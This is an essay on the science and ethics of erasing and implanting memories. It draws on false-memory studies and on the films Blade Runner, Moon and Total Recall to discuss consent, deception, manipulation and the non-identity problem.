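Erasing a memory soon after the event is probably easier, because memories become entangled with others over time. Srivastava, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Glutamatergic lateral habenula neurons modulate consolidation of associative memories* that cells in a small region deep in the brain influence consolidation, the process that makes a new memory last. Erasing a whole life, as Cohaagen's technicians try to do, would probably be much harder. When Erler reviewed the field in 2022, nobody had selectively erased a person's memory of a single event, let alone decades of memories.

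### Planting childhood events in people

Psychologists can plant a memory of an event without surgery. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell told volunteers that, according to their families, they had got lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five and an older woman had found them. NeuWrite San Diego's *Fact or Fiction* (2017) describes one participant, a teenager called Chris, who was sceptical at first but ended up remembering the episode more clearly than some real ones. He could describe the shop and the clothes people wore, although the story he had heard included neither.

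Researchers have used variations of this method since. As *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* describes it, a participant's parent confirms that some event never happened, and the interviewers then tell the participant that the parent remembers it. Over two or three sessions, they encourage the participant to recall it, sometimes with a doctored photograph. Tyrell uses Rachael's picture of herself with her mother in much the same way.

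*Current state of 'lost in the mall'* reports that Ira Hyman and colleagues tried to plant memories of several false events, including spilling a punch bowl at a wedding. In one experiment with 20 students and another with 51, nobody remembered the false event at the first interview, but 20 and 25 per cent respectively did by the last. Participants therefore build the memory themselves over several attempts to remember, whereas Rekall's customers would receive a finished one.

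The measured rate of false memories also depends on what counts as a memory. In *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* (2015), Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter told 30 students that they had committed a crime in early adolescence that brought them into contact with the police. After three interviews, the researchers classified 21 of the 30 as having a false memory of it. Kimberley Wade and colleagues later recoded the interviews with a stricter scheme that separated remembering an event from merely accepting that it happened, and put the rate at between a quarter and a third. Shaw defended her original coding.

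In a replication of the mall experiment, the number of false memories again depended on how they were judged. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) report in *Unringing the bell* that the 123 participants read three true stories from their childhoods and a false one that the researchers had written using real details about the family's shopping trips. One participant read that he had run ahead to look at the Lego in a toy shop and lost his mother. After two interviews, independent coders judged that 35 per cent of participants had a full or partial false memory. When the researchers asked the participants themselves, only 17 (14 per cent) said they remembered the event, although another 64 believed it had happened. *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) also analyses the replication data and reaches the conclusion in its title.

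Suggestion can plant a false memory in a minority of people, and a false belief in many more. This is far from implanting a childhood, because each experiment adds only one or two events to a past that is otherwise true, and the true part does much to make those events believable. One of Greene's participants, who still believed in the event after hearing that it was false, explained that "it's just the whole scene, it makes sense". This method could not give Rachael a childhood, because when the Tyrell Corporation makes her she has no earlier life for a false event to fit into. The memories are also faint. The 17 people who remembered getting lost rated the memory 4.4 out of 10 on average for qualities such as clarity and sound.

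Even weak memories of this kind can influence behaviour. NeuWrite San Diego describes experiments by Loftus's group in which people who came to believe they had once been sick after drinking a certain spirit liked it less afterwards. Tyrell wants the same effect from memories, on a much larger scale.

### Telling people the truth

Greene and colleagues told participants at the end of the second interview that one of the four events was false and asked them to guess which. They then explained that the researchers, not the participant's family, had made up the story. They asked everyone whether they remembered the event and whether they believed it had happened, and asked again three days later.

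| When | People who answered | Remembered the event | Of these, also believed it | Believed it without remembering it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the truth | 123 | 17 | Unknown | 64 | 42 |
| Straight afterwards | 118 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 101 |
| Three days later | 101 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 89 |

Belief in the event dropped sharply within minutes, while memory of it faded more slowly. Most of the people who still remembered the event no longer believed it had happened. The two who both remembered and believed it three days later seem to have been thinking of another time they got lost, which their mothers may have forgotten.

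This weakens the best argument that a fabricated memory is worse than an unnoticed gap. If Ruth's memory of taking penicillin safely is like the memories in these studies, she will probably give it up when corrected. But her doctor has only a hospital record that contradicts her, whereas Greene's participants heard a careful explanation from the people who had deceived them. It is much easier to doubt a memory when the person who made it up admits it.

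Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, tested what happens without such a confession. They interviewed students three times about two true childhood events and two plausible false ones that the students' parents had supposedly reported. The rate of false memories was 27 per cent when interviewers used little suggestion and 56 per cent when they used a great deal, including guided imagery and encouragement to try harder.

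The interviewers then tried to undo the memories without saying which events were false. They reminded the students that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and explained that people partly reconstruct the past when they remember it. The rates fell to about 15 and 25 per cent, while memories of the true events changed much less. A year later, after the researchers had told the students everything, the rate was 5 per cent.

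Beliefs were harder to shift in this study. Greene and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of the students in the high-suggestion group still accepted a false event straight after the explanation about memory. After a year, about a quarter of participants still accepted or remembered one. Some of them may have been right, because parents can forget events such as a child getting lost.

Oeberst's method matters when whoever planted a memory won't admit it, because a person could become suspicious of the memory just by learning how memories go wrong. But the students still had many true memories to compare it with, and even so, general knowledge persuaded them less than an admission persuaded Greene's participants.

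### Memories that outlast belief

The psychologist Jean Piaget vividly remembered a man trying to kidnap him when he was a small child. Thirteen years after the supposed attack, he learned that his nanny had invented it, but he could still picture it. Psychologists call this a nonbelieved memory. Giuliana Mazzoni and colleagues asked 1,593 students whether they had one, and nearly a quarter said yes. Those students rated these memories about as highly as ordinary ones for visual detail, emotional richness and the feeling of reliving the event. The most common reason for no longer believing a memory was that someone had told them the event didn't happen.

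In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (2012), Clark, Nash and colleagues produced such memories on purpose. They filmed 20 people copying a researcher's simple actions, such as saluting or rubbing a table. Two days later, the participants watched a video doctored to suggest that they had performed two extra actions. About four hours later, the researchers told them which clips were fake. The participants rated their belief and memory on a scale from 1 to 8 before and after they learned the truth.

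| Actions | Belief before | Belief after | Memory before | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performed | 7.15 | 6.48 | 7.30 | 6.48 |
| Fake | 5.93 | 2.63 | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| Neither performed nor suggested | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.55 |

After learning the truth, participants believed in the fake actions no more than in actions nobody had suggested, but they still remembered the fake ones more strongly. Their ratings for things they really had done also fell a little, so learning that the clips were fake may have made them somewhat less confident in accurate memories. With 20 participants and trivial actions, the experiment can't show how long such memories last or how much they matter to the people who have them.

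A nonbelieved memory may be fairly harmless when all that matters is how the person acts. Greene and colleagues cite evidence that people's behaviour depends on whether they believe an event happened, not whether they remember it. If Ruth can still picture herself recovering after penicillin but knows she never did, she will tell her doctor the truth. The image may matter more, though, when it is of someone she loves.

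### Rachael and the older Sam learn the truth

Deckard's way of telling Rachael is nothing like the careful explanation Greene's participants received. After telling her whose memories she has, he sees that she is close to tears and takes it back. He claims that he made a bad joke and that she isn't a replicant, and tells her to go home. She doesn't believe him, and leaves while he is getting her a drink.

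Rachael gives up her belief about as quickly as most of the volunteers did, even though Deckard, who convinced her, has just offered her a way to keep it. She also comes to doubt her piano lessons, which he never mentioned. Greene's participants learned which of four stories was false, while Rachael hears about only two memories and has to work out whether the others are real.

Researchers have seen doubt spread in this way on a small scale. *Debriefing works* reports that after people learned that some news stories in an experiment were fake, they were also less likely to form false memories of fake stories they had not seen. This helps people reading the news, but Rachael has no true childhood memories, so doubt that spreads this far leaves her with no memories she can trust from before the Tyrell Corporation made her.

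The older Sam in *Moon* resists longer. The newer Sam is the first to suspect that they are both clones, and the older one won't accept it until he asks GERTY. He has better evidence than Rachael, since he can talk to another man with his face and memories. He then finds recordings of earlier Sams falling ill at the end of their contracts. When he drives out past the jamming equipment and calls the house on Earth, Eve tells him that her mother is dead, and he hears the original Sam's voice in the background. He ends the call and says he wants to go home.

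By then he knows that he has never been to that home, but he still longs for it. Learning the truth about Tess hasn't made him miss her any less. This is consistent with Mazzoni's survey, in which students' nonbelieved memories were as emotionally rich as their others, though the students had stopped believing in single events and Sam has stopped believing in his whole life before the Moon. In Greene's study, people with richer false memories were more likely to keep them after learning the truth. If the same is true of memories as vivid as Sam's, he will keep them all, though this extrapolates a long way from a few people who dimly recalled getting lost.

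### Two kinds of repair

A witness can tell someone the facts she has forgotten, but she could recover the experience only from an intact copy of the memory, or from the original trace if the erasure merely blocked it. Whether repair is possible therefore depends on how the memory was erased. Han's mice could not have recovered their fear because the cells that held it no longer existed, while the rats needed only a different signal to recover theirs. Hauser's memory could be restored as the rats' was, and Cohaagen has the machine to do it.

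Exposing a false memory is much easier and usually takes only a conversation. Oeberst's students began to doubt theirs after hearing just some general facts about memory. The correction is incomplete in a different way, because the person may still picture the event and feel the emotions attached to it after she stops believing it happened.

Undoing a replacement requires both exposing the false memories and restoring the lost ones. If someone proved to Quaid that his wedding never took place, he would still lack Hauser's past and still picture the wedding. So even after learning that all his planted memories are false, a victim of replacement is slightly worse off than a victim of erasure, unless he values the pictures.

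Rachael and the Sams need only the truth, but no real past of their own exists to take the place of the false one.

### Would deleting a false memory be a second injury?

For Greene's participants, deleting a false memory after it had been exposed might complete the repair, because the memory was a week or two old and had little to do with anything else in their lives. If a clinic could remove only the image of the toy shop, a participant would lose almost nothing.

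The older Sam has lived by his false memories for nearly three years. He carved the model of Fairfield because he remembered the town, and he worked on his temper because he remembered Tess leaving. If the company deleted his memories of Tess and Fairfield, he would still have his own three years, but he would no longer understand why he had spent them as he did. He really had those memories and acted on them, so deleting them would damage the only part of his past that is really his.

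Altering one memory might also damage others directly. In Ramirez's mice, planting a false fear weakened a real one, and in Clark's experiment merely telling people about fake clips slightly lowered their confidence in things they had really done. Nobody knows how precisely a machine could remove memories of a marriage that a man has thought about every day.

The case for deletion is strongest when a memory is painful as well as false. Clark and colleagues mention people with memories of severe childhood abuse who later found proof that the abuse could not have happened. Such a person gains nothing from the memory and may suffer whenever it returns. She could reasonably ask someone to remove it, and doing so would not injure her again. Erler describes a less drastic option, memory blunting, which would reduce a memory's emotional force without changing its content. That would spare the older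 Sam some of his grief, but he might not want anyone to make him care less about Tess.

Whoever deletes a false memory also has to decide whether to delete the memory of learning it was false. If Rachael lost the memory of the spider but remembered Deckard reciting it, she would at least know what the Tyrell Corporation had done to her. If she lost that evening too, she wouldn't notice the gap, and Tyrell would face no complaint. If someone deleted every memory that came from Tyrell's niece, Rachael would lose the only childhood she remembers.

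## Consent, deception and control

If someone deleted Rachael's memory of learning that she is a replicant, she might feel better, and Tyrell would never have to answer for what he did. The deletion could be a kindness or a cover-up, depending on who did it, why, and whether she agreed. The same questions apply to the original implant. Tyrell chose what Rachael would believe about herself, hid that choice from her, and stood to benefit from it.

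### Planting a memory and telling a lie

If Tyrell had made Rachael without implants and told her that she had grown up with a mother, a brother and a spider outside her window, he would have been lying. Implanting memories of the same childhood seems at least as bad, but it may not strictly be a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* starts from a dictionary definition of lying as making a false statement in order to deceive, and Tyrell could implant the memories without stating anything to Rachael. The entry criticizes that definition and adds that philosophers haven't agreed on a better one, so "deception" is the safer word.

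A planted memory is harder for the victim to doubt than a lie. If Tyrell had only told Rachael about her supposed past, she could have wondered why she remembered none of it, or what he had to gain. She might still have believed him, but she would have had a chance not to. People question their own memories less often than they question what others tell them, so someone who plants a memory can deceive them without first winning their trust.

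Discovering that a memory was implanted also affects a person differently from discovering an ordinary lie. A woman who catches her husband lying learns not to trust him, but when Rachael learns that her memories are implants, she begins to doubt herself and is no longer sure she ever took piano lessons.

Planting a memory only partly bypasses the victim's judgement, though. Rachael never judges whether the spider she remembers is real, but her judgement works well after that. She remembers a childhood and replicants don't have childhoods, so she concludes that she is human. The deception depends on her reasoning well from the memories Tyrell gave her.

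Philosophers disagree about whether influence is manipulative because it bypasses someone's reason. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate the norms of belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator himself accepts. The paper argues that this account avoids counterexamples that defeat older accounts based on hidden influence, subverted autonomy or bypassed rationality, but that it also fails. Tyrell's memory implant looks manipulative on all of these accounts.

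Secret erasure is harder to classify as deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists a dispute over whether deceiving someone requires giving her a false belief or whether keeping a true one from her is enough. If keeping a true belief from her is enough, every secret erasure is a deception; otherwise, whether it is one depends on what the victim comes to believe about the missing time.

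### Two ways to hide an injury

Suppose a badly stacked pallet falls on a warehouse worker called Marta and damages her shoulder. Her employer knew about the stacking and doesn't want to pay compensation. While Marta is sedated at the company's clinic, a technician erases her memory of the whole week. In a second version of the case, he also gives her a false memory of a quiet week, in which she counted stock and went home on time. The employer's motive, the secrecy and the lack of consent are the same in both versions, and Marta loses the same amount of real memory.

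| What happens next | Marta with the week erased | Marta with a quiet week implanted |
|---|---|---|
| She wakes up | She can't account for a week and wants to know why | Nothing seems to be missing |
| Her shoulder aches | She suspects a connection with the missing week | She blames her mattress |
| A colleague asks how she is after the accident | She asks him what accident he means | She thinks he has mixed her up with someone else |
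| A safety inspector asks about the stacking that week | She says that she doesn't remember | She says, sincerely, that everything was in order |

An employer who only erases the week of the accident has to invent an illness or a fall when Marta asks about the missing time, just as GERTY tells each new Sam that he was in a crash. That is an ordinary lie, and Marta can check it with her colleagues. An employer who implants a quiet week doesn't need a story, because Marta already remembers one and will repeat it to anyone who asks. Erasure destroys her evidence of the accident, whereas replacement also makes her a sincere witness that it never happened.

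In both versions Marta has a claim against the company, but only the missing week gives her much reason to find out about it. If the employer replaced the week to keep her from asking, replacing it was a worse act than erasing it, not just one with worse results. He could reply that the quiet week is kinder because a missing week would frighten her. It probably would, but learning the truth could also end her fear.

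The difference shrinks if the technician can remove just the ten minutes around the accident. Marta might notice very little, and the employer would be counting on her to assume that nothing had happened. That is deception even if deceiving someone requires giving her a false belief. But Marta, like Ruth with her unnoticed gap, would still be easier to correct than a woman with a false memory.

### Ten minutes of a biopsy

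Something close to the ten-minute version seems to have happened in a real operating theatre. In an essay for Time (2007), the surgeon Scott Haig describes a biopsy he had performed more than a decade earlier. His patient, whom he calls Ellen, was afraid of general anaesthesia and agreed to a local anaesthetic, with an anaesthetist in the room and "some sedation" if the doctors thought it necessary. A pathologist who didn't know she was awake then announced over the intercom that she had a terrible cancer. Ellen began screaming about her children. The anaesthetist immediately injected propofol, which put her to sleep and, according to Haig, erased her memory of the previous few minutes.

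Ellen woke up calm. Haig told her the procedure had gone smoothly and that they would have to wait for the final results. She died of the cancer about six years later, and he never told her about the intercom.

The drug may not have erased anything. An addendum to *Memories removed*, McCredie's (2014) column on the case, cites a senior anaesthetist who doubts that propofol affects memories from before the injection. Since Haig never raised the subject with Ellen, she may have remembered more than he thought.

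If the drug did work, people disagree about whether anyone wronged Ellen. The nurses in the room wanted to know how the doctors could take ten minutes from a patient without her consent. McCredie reports that Walter Glannon thinks the injection was justified. The Last Word on Nothing's *Off Our Meds* (2014) also accepts the injection, because a panicking woman with an open wound could have hurt herself, but faults Haig for his later silence. Its defence of the injection is weaker than it looks, because by Haig's own account he had already finished stitching. Its criticism of his silence is stronger. Haig explained that doctors don't discuss provisional results with patients and added, "If she asked me, I would have told her," but if the drug had worked, Ellen had no reason to ask.

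In *Freedom of Memory, Part 2* (2008), the legal scholar Adam Kolber doubts that her consent covered the injection, since she probably had physical pain in mind when she agreed to sedation. He adds that the drug that eased her distress also removed evidence she could have used against the doctors. He thinks a charge of obstructing justice would be unlikely to succeed, and that the anaesthetist could defend himself by arguing he chose the lesser of two evils.

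Marta's employer couldn't use that defence, because he erased her memory of the week to save money. Ellen's doctors would also have struggled to use it if they had implanted a memory of the pathologist calling the lump harmless, because sedation stopped her panic without a false memory.

### Tyrell's cushion and Sam's wages

Tyrell also has a kind-sounding reason for giving replicants memories. In the speech from *Blade Runner* that On the Media quotes, he says that replicants are emotionally inexperienced because they have only a few years to store up experiences. A past gives them a cushion for their emotions and, "consequently, we can control them better". Rachael may well be more comfortable with this cushion. But Tyrell values her comfort for the control it gives him, and he would have the same reason to make her miserable if miserable replicants were easier to manage.

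The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics that people use when reasons have failed and they don't want to use force. One is to induce an emotional state that makes the desired action seem more appropriate than it is. Ordinary manipulators have to do this each time, but in *Blade Runner* Tyrell does it once, by implanting Rachael's memories before she can notice.

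Implanted memories may cushion a replicant's emotions and help control it even without deception. K in *Blade Runner 2049* knows that his memories are implants and still goes to work for the police. Rachael in *Blade Runner* is controlled only while she is deceived. Tyrell tells Deckard that she is beginning to suspect that she is a replicant, and she leaves the company soon after she learns the truth. Two characters are too few to show whether control usually depends on deception.

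In *Moon*, Lunar Industries depends on deception to run its base. A clone with no memories of a family would sooner or later ask why he should spend three years alone on the Moon mining helium-3, and the company would have to pay, persuade or threaten him. The implanted memories of Tess and Eve make that unnecessary. Each Sam works unpaid because he expects to go home to them at the end of his contract.

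An ordinary lie wouldn't have the same effect as the implanted memories in Moon. If GERTY told a clone without memories that a wife called Tess was waiting on Earth, he might believe it and not care. Liars usually have to work with what their victims already want, but Lunar Industries makes a man who wants the return to Tess that it falsely promises. Erasing memories can remove a worker's reason to leave, but it can't give him someone to go home to.

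The company wrongs the Sams in other ways, above all by killing them. But even if it paid each clone a salary and flew him to Earth after three years, it would still have obtained his work by fraud, because he would arrive to find that another man had lived with his wife and brought up his daughter.

### Planted memories for people's own good

Most people would object to Tyrell and Lunar Industries because the companies plant memories to benefit themselves, but they might feel differently about a planted memory that helps the person who has it. Nash, Berkowitz and Roche (2016), in *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories*, asked 758 adults in the United States and Britain to imagine being morbidly obese and seeing a therapist. In the scenario, the therapist gets them talking about childhood memories of food, and they then eat better and lose weight. Months later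 he reveals that he planted some of the memories, after checking with the family that the events never happened. Half the participants read about happy memories of trying vegetables, and half about memories of being sick after ice cream and donuts.

| Statement or question | Average rating (1 = most opposed, 7 = most in favour) |
|---|---|
| It would be acceptable to do this to me | 3.93 |
| It would be acceptable to do this to other obese people | 3.78 |
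| Is it moral? | 3.48 |
| Is it ethical? | 3.47 |

The most common answer to each question was total rejection, and a sizeable minority approved completely, so these lukewarm averages don't reflect how strongly many people felt. Participants minded the happy memories slightly less than the unpleasant ones. Reading statistics about the costs of obesity made no reliable difference. People who like to be in control of their lives were no more hostile than others, though Nash and colleagues had expected them to be.

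In a second survey, 240 people explained their views. Thirty-seven per cent feared harmful consequences. Thirty-two per cent thought that good results couldn't justify the method, often because it involved lying, while 36 per cent thought that they could. Fourteen per cent worried about abuse, including one person who imagined a ruling party using the therapy to "cure" opposition voters. Only 10 per cent objected to the lack of consent, but 23 per cent said that consent would make the therapy more acceptable.

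The researchers also asked what would change if the therapist never told the patient. Twenty-three per cent found this less acceptable, and 7 per cent found it more acceptable, partly because learning the truth might undo the treatment. The rest saw no difference or gave unclear answers. This result weakens the view that secrecy is a large part of what makes the therapy wrong. But some respondents had already rejected the therapy outright and may have seen no point in calling it worse.

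People are also cautious about weakening real memories. In *Attitudes about memory dampening drugs depend on context and country*, Newman, Berkowitz and colleagues (2011) asked Americans and New Zealanders to imagine being assaulted, then asked whether they should have access to a drug that would dampen the memory and whether they would want to take it. Nash and colleagues report that 54 per cent wanted access, but only 18 per cent would take the drug. Americans who imagined themselves as soldiers on a peacekeeping mission were keener on having access than those who imagined themselves as restaurant managers walking home. The drug would only dampen a memory, and the victim would choose to take it, so the two surveys can't show whether people think secret erasure is better or worse than secret replacement.

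People whom researchers have deceived in this way may be more forgiving than people who only imagine it. Murphy, Maher and colleagues, in *How do participants feel about the ethics of rich false memory studies?*, followed up 175 people who had taken part in a replication of the shopping-mall experiment, either as subjects or as relatives who supplied information. They were generally very positive about it and didn't regret taking part. But they had volunteered for research and weren't deceived into doing three years' work, so we can infer little from their approval about how Marta would feel.

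### Rekall's contract

Unlike the therapist, Rekall has its customer's consent. The customer asks for a false memory, pays for it and chooses the details. But he wants to remember having been to Mars, and in Dick's story this works only if he forgets buying the memory, so he also agrees in advance to let the company deceive him.

A person can coherently consent to being deceived. Someone might ask her friends to throw her a surprise party one day and lie to her about it beforehand. But she learns the truth at the party, while Rekall's customer is supposed to believe in his holiday for the rest of his life. Once the implant works, he can't change his mind, because he doesn't know he agreed to be deceived. In the film, the salesman promises Quaid his money back if his brain can tell the difference, but only a customer whose implant has failed could claim the refund.

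So the customer has to consent to everything in advance. Rekall must be honest about the risks, and it must not treat his signature as permission for whatever suits it later. It breaks the second rule almost at once. Quaid agrees to sedation and a memory of Mars, and when the procedure goes wrong, the staff erase his memory of the visit. Ellen's anaesthetist probably also went beyond what his patient had agreed to, but he was trying to relieve her distress, while Rekall's staff are only protecting the company.

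A more careful company could leave a sealed account of the procedure with someone the customer trusts. He would still believe he had taken the holiday, but the truth would be available if he became ill or began to have doubts. However, he could not consent on behalf of the friends who will believe his stories about Mars.

### Hauser's signature

Cohaagen would say that Hauser's consent was far better than Quaid's at Rekall, because Hauser knew the plan, helped to design it and volunteered. But the main evidence for this is a recording by Hauser, who also made the first recording, in which he claimed to have defected. One of the two is a lie, and Cohaagen, who shows Quaid the second, badly wants him to accept it. Quaid can't tell which is true, because the procedure removed any memory of whether he agreed to it.

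When a man has supposedly asked to have his memories replaced, the people who carried out the procedure may be the only ones who remember what he said. A patient who agrees to a knee operation, by contrast, can later tell a court what the surgeon promised him. Anyone who wanted to replace a man's memories without permission would have every reason to claim that he had volunteered.

If Hauser did volunteer, his consent may excuse the procedure that turned him into Quaid without justifying one that turns Quaid back into Hauser. Quaid never agreed to anything. If he is a new person, Hauser could not consent for him. If they are the same man, Cohaagen can argue that Hauser bound himself in advance, as Ulysses did when he told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. But Ulysses wanted to protect himself from a brief madness and expected to be glad of the ropes afterwards, whereas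 Quaid is sane and has his own reasons for refusing.

Hauser's consent also does not extend to Melina and the rebels, whom Quaid unknowingly deceives. Erasure without replacement would not have deceived them, because Hauser would have had no cover story.

### Melina and GERTY

In *Total Recall*, Cohaagen tells Melina that he will have her reprogrammed, and she fights him. The procedure would have wronged her because she refuses it, even though nobody deceives her. Deception therefore isn't the only thing that can make altering a mind wrong.

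If Cohaagen's machine had worked, though, Melina would probably have stopped objecting, and might have said she was happy with him. Some people in Nash's second survey said they would want the therapy for themselves or for someone they knew, and one who had struggled with her weight said she wouldn't be upset if someone helped her this way. If such a patient were glad of her better health afterwards, that would be some evidence the treatment was worth having. But Melina's contentment would be what Cohaagen had ordered, so it couldn't count as evidence that she would have agreed.

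GERTY's case is nearly the reverse of Melina's. GERTY tells the newer Sam that its records of the past day could put him in danger, and suggests that he erase them by rebooting it. It knows what it will lose and why, and it gains no false memories. It may not be able to consent in the full sense, since the company presumably built it to put Sam's needs first. But Sam doesn't trick it or override a refusal, and the erasure serves the purpose GERTY gave for it.

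Erasing GERTY's memory does deceive the rescue crew, who will find a robot that sincerely knows nothing about an escape, much as the rebels meet a Quaid who sincerely knows nothing about Hauser. But the crew has come prepared to kill, and keeping information from would-be killers is one of the easiest deceptions to defend. The erasure also destroys evidence of what Lunar Industries had done, but this matters less because the newer Sam is on his way to Earth, where he can testify against the company.

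### A limited right to alter one's own memory

Kolber thinks people should have considerable freedom to do to themselves what GERTY suggests. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, had raised concerns about drugs that dampen traumatic memories. Kolber replies in *Therapeutic Forgetting* that many of these concerns assume, without good reason, that our natural mental abilities are better than altered ones. He argues that our interest in controlling our own minds is so personal that it entitles us to "a certain freedom of memory", although the drugs may need some regulation. Racine and Affleck (2016) similarly argue in *Changing Memories* that ethical worries about such technologies shouldn't override individual decisions in the clinic.

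Kolber (2014), in *The limited right to alter memory*, begins with patients who wake up during major surgery. McCredie puts the rate at one or two in every thousand, and some develop symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder. Kolber says that if doctors could erase the memory, patients should ordinarily be able to choose this, and that there would be little to lose.

His exception is a patient who wakes during an operation, unable to speak, and overhears two surgeons planning to set fire to the hospital. If nobody could prosecute the surgeons without the patient's testimony, the patient may have a duty to keep the memory, however much it hurts, and the state could plausibly stop him from erasing it. Symons summarises the argument in *The ethics of memory alteration*, writing that although we think of our memories as our property, this doesn't give us an unlimited right to alter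 them.

The right to change a memory belongs to the person whose memory it is, so it gives no permission to Cohaagen, Tyrell or Marta's employer. It counts against them, because Marta's employer overrides the same interest in controlling her own mind that lets her choose to forget her accident. Even her own choice could have limits, because if the pallets are still unsafe, her colleagues need somebody who remembers what happened.

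Kolber writes about dampening and erasing memories, not replacing them, but his exception seems to apply more strongly to replacement. If the patient erased what he had overheard, he could not help the police, but if he replaced it with a memory of the surgeons chatting about football, he would give the police a false account.

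## Can a being be wronged by the past it was made with?

Kolber's freedom of memory applies to people who already have memories to protect. Rachael and the Sams in *Moon* had none before their makers implanted some. Tyrell could say that he took nothing from Rachael and that she would not exist without the implants. Philosophers discuss the same defence in a puzzle about ordinary children.

### The non-identity problem

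Parfit imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who chooses to have a child. Most people think she should wait until she is old enough to bring one up well. But if she waits several years, she will conceive from a different egg, and the child will be somebody else. The child she has now gets a poor start, but if she had waited, he would not have existed. As long as his life is worth living, it is hard to say that she has made him worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

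The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a harsher case by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. For $50,000, a couple agree to conceive a child and hand him over at birth to a rich man as a slave. The child suffers, but his life is worth living. If the couple had refused, they would almost certainly have conceived at another moment and had a different child. Kavka calls what they do outrageous, yet the slave can't say he would have been better off if they had refused.

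Tyrell could defend himself in the same way.

1. Without the niece's memories, Rachael would never have existed.
2. Rachael's life is worth living.
3. An act makes someone worse off only if they would have been better off without it.
4. So implanting the memories did not make Rachael worse off.
5. An act wrongs someone only if it makes them worse off.
6. So implanting the memories did not wrong Rachael.

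Some philosophers accept conclusions like this one. David Boonin suspects that we condemn such choices only because a hard life usually means that somebody has made it harder, and we forget that these cases are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who keep the difference in mind still think the choices are wrong.

Others say that an act can be bad without being bad for anyone. On their view the girl should wait because her later child would have a better life, whoever it turned out to be. They could criticise Tyrell if he might have made a happier replicant instead, but that criticism gives Rachael no complaint of her own. Showing that Tyrell wronged her requires denying either that she needed the memories to exist or that a wrong always leaves its victim worse off.

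### A Sam woken without a past

Unlike the girl's later child, who would come from a different egg, a Sam without the original's memories would come out of the same drawer as a Sam with them. Dirks describes hundreds of inactive clones stored beneath the launch area, and says that GERTY implants the memories when it wakes one. The clones all have the same genes, so presumably each Sam's particular body makes him a different person from the next, and GERTY could have woken the same body without the memories. If so, a Sam can compare his life with another he might have had.

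Lunar Industries could answer that a man is more than his body, and that a Sam with no wife, home town or bad temper would be someone else. That is easier to believe of a Sam with no memories than of one whose memories are slightly different. The company already edits the memories, and it would be odd if removing one more birthday memory made him a different person. We know less about Rachael. Chew, who makes the replicants' eyes, says that Tyrell designs their minds, but nobody explains whether Tyrell adds memories to a finished brain or builds the brain around them.

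Even if the comparison is fair, the blank Sam might be worse off. The company could argue that a borrowed past benefits its owner in three ways.

A false past might benefit a new being by giving him language and skills, since a grown man who woke knowing nothing couldn't speak, read a warning light or put on a spacesuit. But he could have this knowledge without remembering anyone's life, as the case of Kent Cochrane suggests. Cochrane's amnesia took his memories of events in his own life but left much of his general knowledge. Roy Batty, who leads the fugitive replicants in *Blade Runner*, misquotes William Blake and finds a checkmate against Tyrell, though nobody suggests that he has another person's memories. Engineers might not be able to copy knowledge from a brain without copying the experiences behind it, but the false past would then be a side effect of the method rather than a benefit.

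Attachment is a stronger argument for giving Sam the memories. A blank Sam wouldn't miss Tess, but he would have nobody to love and only GERTY to talk to. The remembered marriage gives each Sam someone he hopes to return to and a reason to control his temper. However, he can never meet the woman he loves, and he needs the memory of her so badly because the company keeps him alone.

Tyrell's cushion has a similar flaw. In Netrunner's transcript, Bryant, the police captain who sends Deckard after the replicants, says that the designers expected them to develop emotions after a few years, so they built in a four-year lifespan as a fail-safe. Tyrell's company gives replicants short lives, then offers a false childhood to make up for their lack of experience. Rachael may well be better off with the implants than without them, but her makers also determined what her life would be like without them.

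The third benefit is stability. A man with no past might panic on the far side of the Moon, but the older Sam stays fairly steady for nearly three years. This seems to benefit him, but only until he learns the truth.

Makers may even have a duty to provide some of these things. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that whoever creates a being with a mind like ours takes on a responsibility similar to a parent's and should give it a fair chance of a satisfactory life. They add that makers should avoid choosing features that would doom it to pointless misery. The first duty might justify giving a lonely clone some memories, but the second counts against including a wife he can never reach.

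### Telling Sam on the first day

Suppose GERTY woke a Sam with all the original's memories and told him at once that they belonged to another man, who had gone home long ago, and that Tess was dead. He would grieve from the start, but he would keep the language, the skills and much of the affection that came with the memories. The non-identity defence does little to justify deceiving him. Perhaps this Sam couldn't have existed without the memories, but he could certainly have existed without being wrong about where they came from, since learning the truth an hour after waking wouldn't make him a different man.

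*Moon* contains a rough version of this comparison, because the newer Sam learns the truth roughly a week after he wakes and the older one after nearly three years. The newer Sam is furious, and during a fight he wrecks the other's model of Fairfield. But he works out that there must be a hidden room, plans the escape and gives evidence against the company on Earth. The older Sam has recorded more than a hundred messages to Tess that never left the base, and when he finds out, he can do little for himself. He is also dying by then, so the timing doesn't fully explain the contrast, but the contrast suggests that the truth does more harm the longer someone has lived without it.

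Even if Lunar Industries told a Sam Bell clone early on that he was a clone, he would still long for a woman he had never met because somebody had decided that he should. A more considerate maker could wake him with only language and skills, explain what he was, and ask whether he wanted another man's memories. Tyrell and Lunar Industries could not have asked for consent before there was anyone to ask, but they could have waited to add the memories. They would still have needed permission from the people whose lives they were copying.

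### Owing one's existence to a lie

Lunar Industries could also defend itself by arguing that it would never have woken a Sam if it had had to tell him the truth, so he owes his existence to the lie. Some of the philosopher David Heyd's writing would support this. He seems to think that if makers were free not to create someone, nothing they choose about that person's life can make things worse for him, even when they could have given the same person a better life.

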